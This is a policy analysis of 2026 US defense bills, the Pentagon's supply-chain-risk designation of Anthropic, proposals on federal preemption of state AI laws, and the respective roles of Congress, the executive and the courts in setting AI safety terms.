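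Another provision would set up a central record of failures and near misses, and a further one would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a wider ban that also covered choosing nuclear targets, but the committee left that out.

The proposal would make "any lawful use" contracts somewhat safer. The Secretary can now loosen the directive alone, but under the proposal, removing the requirements for human judgment and a shutdown method would take a new statute. The protection is incomplete because the text also requires the Pentagon to follow its own policy, which the Pentagon could still revise. The committee also largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so its position is far from Anthropic's.

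The framework has support from both parties. It largely follows a bill that Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons introduced on June 8, and the Republican majority accepted it into the committee's draft two days later. Reed is in line to chair the committee in January.

The House put more emphasis on speed. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* describes a program to track and fix AI incidents and weaknesses across the department, and a framework for approving and deploying new models faster. MeriTalk's summaries mention nothing like the Senate's requirements for autonomous weapons. Both bills include incident recording, so it is the AI provision most likely to remain after negotiations.

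**Surveillance.** The Senate text is less specific about domestic surveillance than competing proposals from Democratic senators, including Adam Schiff, Elissa Slotkin and Mark Kelly. This is a significant weakness because it could leave open the legal gap Anthropic warned about, which lets agencies buy Americans' data without a warrant. OpenAI's amended contract explicitly mentions purchased data. If the final bill does not, the clearer limit will be in one company's contract and will last only as long as that contract.

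**Contract terms.** No heading in the acquisition part of the Senate bill mentions developers' usage policies or "any lawful use." Field reports that the House bill would limit the use of certain standard clauses in contracts for commercial products. This might spare AI companies some paperwork, but the Pentagon could still demand in negotiations that they allow all lawful uses. The Senate bill has a section on reporting "other transaction" agreements, the flexible agreements that the Pentagon favors for prototypes. Reports could help lawmakers find out what terms AI companies have accepted.

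Both bills address what a supplier can withhold from the military after a sale, but in connection with repairs. They would give the armed services more access to the technical data needed to fix their equipment. House Armed Services chairman Mike Rogers has cast doubt on whether major reforms will make it into the final bill, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If Congress cannot agree on repair rights, it will probably also struggle to agree on who decides what an AI model may do.

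**Supply chain designations.** The Senate bill has sections on information about supply chain risk and on a new Pentagon unit to coordinate work on the subject. As their titles suggest, both cover gathering and sharing information. They leave open what an American company must do to count as a supply chain risk, the question that divided the courts in Anthropic's cases.

| Subject | House bill | Senate committee bill |
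|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No comparable rules in MeriTalk's summaries | Human judgment, shutdown methods, testing and records; no AI decision to launch nuclear weapons |
| AI incidents | Program to track and fix them | Central repository of failures and near misses |
| Adopting AI | Faster approval of new models | Department-wide system for AI agents, with security standards |
| Contract terms | Fewer standard clauses for commercial products | Reporting on "other transaction" agreements |
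| Supply chain risk | Sourcing bans and risk frameworks, as Field describes both bills | Information requirements and a coordinating unit |

The Senate Armed Services Committee also wants a study of whether the Pentagon could use more commercial cloud software on classified networks. This request could affect control over military AI more than its wording suggests, because a developer that runs a model as a cloud service can keep its own safeguards in place.

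### The negotiated text

In late November, staff from the House and Senate armed services committees were still negotiating a compromise between a House bill and a Senate committee draft, which the full Senate had not passed. The compromise's AI provisions remained unsettled in early December. Both chambers must approve it before Trump can sign it. If that does not happen before January 3, the bills will expire and the committees will have to start again under Democratic chairs.

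A dispute over a new military command shows how much the executive can do before Congress legislates. The Senate bill would authorize a command for robotic and autonomous systems. The Pentagon has set its own schedule and aims to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, even though Rogers has signaled doubts about including the command in the final act. The Pentagon still wants legislation to give the command authority to buy equipment, so Congress keeps some leverage.

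Restrictions on computer chips have drawn more support in Congress than restrictions on models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers from both parties want to add export restrictions to the defense bill. A revised version of one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and prevent Chinese users from accessing them remotely. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries supported adding chip restrictions. Their agreement suggests that Congress can act quickly against a foreign rival, though it is much slower to regulate American developers.

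### Changing FASCSA and requiring tests

The D.C. Circuit read the FASCSA definition broadly. Congress could narrow it by stating that a restriction the supplier discloses before a sale is not manipulation unless the supplier intends to deceive or harm the government. Congress could also require notice before an exclusion unless waiting would cause serious damage. Agencies could still refuse to buy a model or end a developer's contract, but they could no longer treat the developer as a saboteur just for restrictions it had disclosed before the sale.

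The government could reasonably object that a disclosed refusal can still endanger soldiers if another contractor has built the model deep into a weapon, and that ending the Pentagon's own contract would not remove the model. Congress could address this by letting the Pentagon order the model out of particular systems without declaring the whole company a risk. Congress would also have to say whether the new definition applied to existing designations, because otherwise Anthropic's might remain in place.

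Proposals in recent years have mostly tried to strengthen FASCSA instead. A 2024 House bill would have given the interagency council more authority. The bipartisan No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in 2025, would have the council list AI products from foreign adversaries and would generally keep agencies from buying them. Neither bill was written to address a dispute over an American company's safety limits.

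Bills on frontier models vary much more. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the strictest of the major proposals, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing program, and a developer that released a model without doing so could owe at least $1 million a day. The voluntary framework of June 2026 has no such penalty. A mandatory program would also give every developer the same basic duties, whereas an export control letter applies only to the company that receives it.

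The FRONTIER Act takes a milder approach. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, the same initial threshold as Biden's revoked reporting order. Trahan has been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and add audit and disclosure requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

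In the original bill, the disputed section of the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from placing certain new duties on AI developers. Congress had already rejected a broader version of this idea.

### State AI laws after the Senate's 99–1 vote

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators tied it to federal broadband money, but on July 1 they voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules. Opponents, including many Republican governors and attorneys general, wanted to keep state protections until Congress replaced them.

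Republican lawmakers circulated new preemption language that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to include it in the fiscal 2026 NDAA, but MeriTalk reported in December that negotiators had left it out despite Trump's support.

Trump then acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for money that BEAD, a federal broadband program, provides for purposes other than building networks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes both measures.

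The two parts of the order have different legal bases. The President needs no statute to tell the Justice Department which lawsuits to bring, but the department still has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. A conflict with the executive order alone is not enough, because the Constitution gives federal laws and treaties precedence over state law, and an executive order is neither. With few federal AI statutes to cite, the task force has to rely on broader claims, such as that a state burdens interstate commerce or compels speech.

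The funding condition is easier to challenge. Congress controls federal spending and can attach conditions to grants, as long as it states them clearly. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit ruled that Trump could not withhold grants from cities that limited cooperation with immigration officers without authorization from Congress. A state that lost broadband money could make the same argument. The government would reply that Congress gave the Commerce Department discretion over BEAD and that AI rules affect how states use modern networks. That connection between AI rules and broadband is weak, especially as Congress had just declined to pass a moratorium.

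The 99–1 vote makes it very hard to claim that Congress had quietly approved the order. It does not prove that Congress opposed every part of it, since senators had many reasons for their votes. In Justice Jackson's terms from the steel seizure case, the funding condition is at best in the "zone of twilight."

Trump's administration also tried to use the Federal Trade Commission to preempt state AI laws. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law such as Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is probably right that a policy statement alone cannot do so, since such statements announce an agency's view and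 do not bind courts or states. A final regulation that Congress had clearly authorized would have a better chance.

### Results without a court ruling

A year after the order, neither the Justice Department's task force nor the FTC's theory had led to a court ruling against a state AI law, but some of the laws had changed. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 act, which covered AI used in important decisions such as hiring and lending. On May 14, 2026, before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements." The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but the legislature had already delayed the original act in 2025 because businesses complained.

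In Utah, the administration helped stop a state AI bill by sending a letter. The bill, sponsored by Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. On February 12, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter explains that outcome more convincingly than the lawsuit explains the outcome in Colorado.

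The pressure did not always work. Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, asked for a veto. Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary in June with 69.5 percent of the vote, and he plans to reintroduce his bill. States seem most likely to respond to the pressure when their leaders already share the administration's politics or doubt the law in question.

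In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI. In June, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released a draft that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)) and write existing federal AI programs into statute (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026)). The same month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing a three-year freeze.

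The FRONTIER Act is narrower than a general moratorium. It would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. Trahan's November 19 outline would change this to "floor preemption," under which federal law sets a minimum and more protective state laws remain in effect.

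A floor would be easier to apply to deadlines than to audits. If federal law gave developers 30 days to report an incident, a state could keep a 15-day deadline, like the one Fiefia proposed, but not a 60-day one. With audits, a state might require one every year by any qualified firm, while federal law required one every two years by a government-approved firm. Judges would have to decide which rule was more protective, unless Congress named an agency to do it.

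The industry would gain less from a floor, since a nationwide company would still have to meet the strictest state's rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports CCIA's count of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, 131 of which became law. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions and is poor evidence for any particular bill.

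The sides are closer than the fight over the moratorium suggests. At a December 1 panel, EPIC's Alan Butler accepted that a strong enough federal law could provide a common standard (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and CCIA's Matt Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective." A bill with serious federal duties for frontier developers and limited preemption might satisfy all three, but the White House has asked for light duties and broad preemption.

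### What changes on January 3, 2027

Democrats will hold at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count, which appears to include independents who vote with the party. They will control the agenda but be well short of the votes needed to legislate against Trump's wishes.

| Action in the new Congress | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
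|---|---|---|
| Issue subpoenas and hold hearings | A committee majority, in most cases | None |
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 if everyone votes | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate | 31 and 11 |

Investigations will probably change first. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, plans to bring back its oversight subcommittee and examine "contracts and other financial support awarded to private companies." His committee could demand the unreleased classified-network agreements with Google, xAI and others, and ask Hegseth which alternatives he considered before excluding Anthropic. The Pentagon might refuse to provide some documents or insist on classified handling, and a court fight over a subpoena could last months. Even so, lawmakers could learn considerably more than is now public.

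The new majority may struggle to coordinate this work. As of October, Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. The House already has a bipartisan AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members, which can draft bills but cannot issue subpoenas.

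Democratic chairs will also write the first drafts of the fiscal 2028 defense and spending bills, starting from the budget request due in early February. They could include the surveillance limits that the 2026 Senate draft lacked, a narrower definition of supply chain risk, or a ban on spending money to enforce a particular exclusion. Trump could veto a defense bill over any of these, but he would lose the programs he wants in it. That did not stop him from vetoing a defense bill in 2020, and whether it stops him this time depends on how badly each side needs the rest of the bill.

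The Defense Production Act gives Congress a more direct opportunity. If the outgoing Congress extends it for only a few months, the new majorities will decide whether to renew it, and could do so on the condition that it never be used to force a developer to change its safety terms or retrain a model. A President who refused that condition would risk losing the power to give military orders priority. Democrats would also take a risk, because the Pentagon uses that power in nearly all its contracts, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

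## The case for and against executive control of AI safety terms

While Congress debates frontier AI, executive branch officials and developers are settling most safety terms between themselves. Defenders of this arrangement say that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the government uses AI. Critics mostly accept that the government can choose what it buys, but they object when officials punish a company for refusing their terms.

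### Who holds each view

Outside the government, the America First Policy Institute is the main defender of executive control. The institute's Joel Thayer wants "those most accountable to the American people," not companies seeking profit, to set the terms of war. The institute also told the D.C. Circuit that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

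Hegseth made the point more crudely in congressional testimony in the spring, saying that Anthropic's leader "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do," according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Anthropic never asked for that much, but even a limited veto over military operations would trouble many people who have nothing against the company.

Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, describes another argument, based on Anthropic's own statements about the threats frontier models pose to the world. A company that considers its technology so dangerous cannot easily claim that the public should leave decisions about it to the company. The danger is a reason for public rules of some kind, but it does not show that a Secretary of Defense should make them in private contract talks.

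The critics include the government's own suppliers. *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which TechNet filed with three other technology associations, defends the predictable terms and legal channels for disputes that ordinary contracting provides. The associations fear that these would do little to protect suppliers if an agency could turn a contract dispute into a security designation. Many of their members sell to the Pentagon, so they have a commercial interest in limiting its power, but they also know how its rules work in practice.

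The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, opposed the exclusion because it thinks government overreach damages markets. It conceded that the government can refuse to deal with a company that will not meet its terms. The foundation and the Pentagon therefore agree that Hegseth could have bought another company's model, which narrows the dispute.

Legal scholars were debating regulation by contract long before this case. Jody Freeman argued in *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003) that governments can use contracts to make private companies respect public values such as fairness and openness. Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger were more worried, arguing in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies buying machine-learning systems often adopt policy choices hidden in the design, with little outside expertise or public participation. They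 wanted agencies to treat these purchases as policymaking.

These scholarly views are compatible, because a contract can contain a good rule that officials wrote through a bad process. GSA's data clause, which went through two public drafts, comes much closer to what Mulligan and Bamberger wanted than the Pentagon's classified-network agreements do.

### President, Congress and courts

Each branch has strengths that the others lack, as the events of 2025 and 2026 illustrate.

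| | President and agencies | Congress | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Very fast: Commerce restricted Fable 5 three days after its release | Slow: the fiscal 2027 defense bill was still unsettled in December | Mixed: Judge Lin blocked the first measures within weeks but took until August to rule fully |
| Technical and classified knowledge | Strongest: CAISI's testers found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | Depends on others: the 2026 defense act asks the Pentagon to study very advanced AI and report back | Weakest: Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" |
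| Public participation | Uneven: GSA took comments, but Commerce did not publish its export letter | Strongest: 203 state lawmakers weighed in on a draft law | Limited: outside groups can file briefs, as TechNet did |
| Durability | Weak: Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day back in office | Strong: the AI in Government Act of 2020 still binds OMB | Strong unless a higher court disagrees: *Kahn* dates from 1979 |
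| Reach | Wide under export law, narrow under a contract: GSA's clause covers only those who sign and their subcontractors | Widest: the FRONTIER Act would cover every developer above a computing threshold | Narrow: Lin's injunction left the FASCSA designation in place |
| Accountability | Elections, though most of the classified-network contracts remain secret | Elections and recorded votes, such as the 99–1 vote on state AI laws | Published reasons, as in both Anthropic rulings, but no elections |

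The executive branch's speed and knowledge are good reasons to let it test models and respond to emergencies, but weaker reasons to let it write lasting rules alone, because such rules can usually wait for a public debate. Government expertise also helps only if the deciding official uses it. Michael's risk memo warned that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, a claim the government later abandoned.

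Courts have limited ability to correct such mistakes when they defer to the executive on security. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Burke Kappler of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which also signed TechNet's brief, quotes the majority's call for "more deference" to the Pentagon's security assessments. Greater deference makes the agency's own procedures more important, since they may be the only serious check on its factual claims.

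Thayer's accountability argument is strong when the alternative to executive control is control by a company, but weaker when the alternative is Congress. Voters elect members of Congress too, and lawmakers have to vote on a bill in public. A President answers for every decision of his administration in a single election, and few people are likely to choose a candidate because of the wording of an AI contract.

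### What the government's business is worth

The Pentagon agreed in 2025 to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years, or at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company's run-rate revenue, an annual estimate based on current sales, was $14 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The agreement was worth at most about 0.7 percent of that revenue. By May the run rate had passed $47 billion, which reduced the share to about 0.2 percent.

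Other direct sales to the government add little. The Congressional Research Service found one other award, of $18,960 from the State Department. Anthropic told investors that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. A military contract also brings benefits beyond revenue, such as prestige and contacts with officials, but Anthropic could afford to lose the money.

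A company risks more by refusing the government's terms if the government can also drive away its other customers. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. The company had a reason to give the court a high figure, but its dependence on a few large customers makes the claim believable.

Two customers provide about one-fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Both companies supply the Pentagon's classified networks. *Anthropic verso il Nasdaq* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at more than $16 billion, so one-fifth would be about $3.2 billion. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $50 million over six months. If the two customers are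 SpaceX and Microsoft, Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings threatened more than 60 times as much revenue from them alone as the Pentagon could have withheld under its own agreement.

This is an estimate of what was at stake, and actual losses would have depended on how the two customers responded. The surviving FASCSA designation puts much less at risk because it covers only work for the Pentagon. Still, the comparison shows why officials gain so much leverage when they go beyond refusing to buy a product and control what their suppliers buy.

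### Can purchasing raise safety standards?

A government that buys from every major developer can ask all of them for the same test or disclosure. If developers sell roughly the same model to everyone, other customers benefit too. TechNet's members already hold security certifications that the government requires, and some use Claude to check that their products meet the certification requirements. Purchasing rules can therefore change how technology companies work, at least in security.

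A serious objection to setting safety terms through procurement is that federal AI contracts are small. A developer will probably agree to publish a model card or run an extra test for a contract worth 1 percent of its revenue, but it is unlikely to delay its best model for months. It could also make a safer version for the government and leave the commercial one unchanged. Purchasing conditions are most likely to spread when they are easy to meet or when other customers want the same thing.

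Federal law also encourages agencies to buy products as they are. A 1994 statute directs agencies to buy commercial products where practicable, and commercial contracts normally use the seller's terms. Agencies can add clauses that implement a law or executive order or match standard commercial practice. A President can therefore add a safety condition by executive order, but the more agencies customize their purchases, the more they lose the speed and low cost Congress wanted from commercial purchasing.

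### Purchasing can also remove safeguards

If the government regulates AI safety mainly through contracts, a President who wants fewer limits on AI can use the same power that another used to require safety tests. Under its "any lawful use" policy, for example, the Pentagon asks developers to give up their own restrictions, and only Anthropic is known to have refused.

Supporters of the Pentagon's policy can reply that the law still limits what the military does, and that a company unhappy with the terms can sell to someone else.

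That reply is much weaker if refusing the Pentagon's terms can lead to exclusion. On November 20, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was a supply chain risk because its terms of service ruled out things the Pentagon needed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His examples of forbidden uses, battlefield management and weapons development, were considerably broader than the two limits Anthropic defended in the negotiations.

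Michael's explanation supports the government's position that it was responding to Anthropic's terms rather than its speech. It also supports the critics' main complaint, because he described an ordinary disagreement over terms of service as a security threat. CCIA warns that defining security threats this broadly could let the government use the exclusion law to coerce suppliers.

Other industries could face the same problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send employees into a war zone without enough protection. The Pentagon could sensibly hire a different company for that job, but it would be much harder to justify making every other contractor stop using the first one.

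### Has the dispute made companies more cautious?

Companies that fear exclusion may stop criticizing the government or defending limits it dislikes. That could deprive officials and the public of warnings from the people who know the models best. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic argues the D.C. ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The evidence so far shows that contractors have been harmed, but there is little clear proof that other developers have stopped speaking out.

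The Congressional Research Service reports that some defense contractors stopped using Claude after February 27, while others waited to see how the dispute would end. TechNet told the court that some of its members had found no good substitute for certain uses and that replacing Claude would take at least six months in some cases. Companies had used Claude to write code at many levels of their products, and some could no longer tell which lines it had written.

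Anthropic had told customers that the section 3252 designation affected only their direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, but contractors were less sure. According to TechNet, officials were demanding action within days or weeks, although the Pentagon had given itself 180 days. The associations did not identify the affected companies or total their costs, so their account is better evidence that disruption occurred than of how large it was.

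The Pentagon said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reports. It also promised to stop relying on a single provider. Having several suppliers makes each one easier to replace. This strengthens the Pentagon's position in negotiations and weakens its argument that it needs the power to exclude suppliers in order to get acceptable terms.

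The dispute may have helped Anthropic with the public. Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US chart on February 28, and users reportedly uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon. The exclusion also did not deter investors. Anthropic went public on November 19 at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and its shares closed that day at $97.17, above the $83 offering price.

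The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation predicted in April that the government's actions would likely "cripple Anthropic's ability to do business." That prediction now looks wrong, because Anthropic has grown. But Lin had already blocked Hegseth's commercial ban by April, so the growth does not show that the company could have withstood the full ban.

The shares fell to about $87 before trading opened on November 20, the day of Michael's interview. They had already dropped from a high of $115.10 the day before, so the interview explains at most part of the decline.

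*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra contract protections. Companies disclose risks partly to avoid lawsuits if something goes wrong, so this warning is weak evidence that customers have already changed their plans.

Anthropic warned investors that its safety positions could lead to "disproportionate regulatory action," according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). But it plans to keep speaking about AI policy, and Axios concluded that it had no plans to change its behavior, according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026). Anthropic had $16 billion in half-year revenue, so it can take that risk more easily than a startup can.

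The other developers' acceptance of the Pentagon's terms is ambiguous evidence, because they may have feared exclusion, agreed with the policy or wanted the business. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he was trying to "save" Anthropic as its negotiations failed, according to internal messages described in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). OpenAI's agreement is therefore poor evidence that Altman approved of how the government treated Anthropic.

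The evidence of intimidation would be stronger if a developer had withdrawn safety research, dropped a limit it had publicly defended or refused to bid on federal work because of the designation. No prominent example is public, though a frightened company would have little reason to announce one. Trade groups have predicted a "chilling effect on U.S. innovation," and former defense officials joined a letter warning Congress that entrepreneurs and investors cannot build around such a market. Both predictions are plausible, but neither group has shown that this has happened.

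Foreign customers' sudden loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June reportedly renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology. If those efforts succeed, the US government will have less influence over which models those countries use and how safe they are.

### Possible divisions of labor

Under one proposal, Congress would set minimum safety standards and executive agencies would run the tests. A statute could specify which developers must test their models, which dangers they must test for and what happens if a model fails. CAISI could keep the tests up to date, and the NSA could handle the classified ones. This would make better use of the executive branch's expertise without letting each new President decide whether testing is required.

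Congress would need to avoid writing today's technical assumptions permanently into law. The Congressional Research Service suggested in *Regulating AI* (Harris, 2025) that AI rules may need periodic review and flexibility. Congress could let an agency adjust the tests each year but require a new vote to abolish them. Anthropic asked Congress in 2025 to authorize CAISI permanently, though authorization alone would not make testing mandatory.

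A statutory minimum would also protect against purchasing officials who want fewer safeguards. Agencies could ask for more than the law required but could not agree to less. The military might need exceptions, for example to study how a model could help an attacker. Congress could allow exceptions on the condition that an official approve each one in writing and notify the relevant committees.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress itself consider clarifying the rules for sensitive uses of AI, such as public surveillance. Lawmakers could decide whether, and under what conditions, agencies may use AI to build profiles of Americans from purchased data. The same rules would then apply to every supplier, so Americans' privacy would no longer depend on which company won a contract.

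A second set of proposals would give American suppliers notice and a hearing before the government excludes them. FASCSA already provides notice and time to respond in ordinary cases, and TechNet's members mostly want the Pentagon to follow those steps. But the law's exception for urgent cases let Hegseth act before taking them.

Congress could make an emergency exclusion expire after 60 days unless the agency gave the company a hearing and issued a new decision. An official who had not taken part in the contract negotiations could run the hearing. The Pentagon could then respond immediately to a hidden backdoor but would not be able to exclude a company indefinitely without a review.

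The Pentagon could object that a hearing might reveal intelligence sources or delay the removal of a dangerous product. A temporary exclusion would address the delay, and lawyers with security clearances could review classified evidence.

Notice to Congress would be more useful if it also included the expected cost to contractors. Lawmakers could then question the decision before contractors spent months removing a product.
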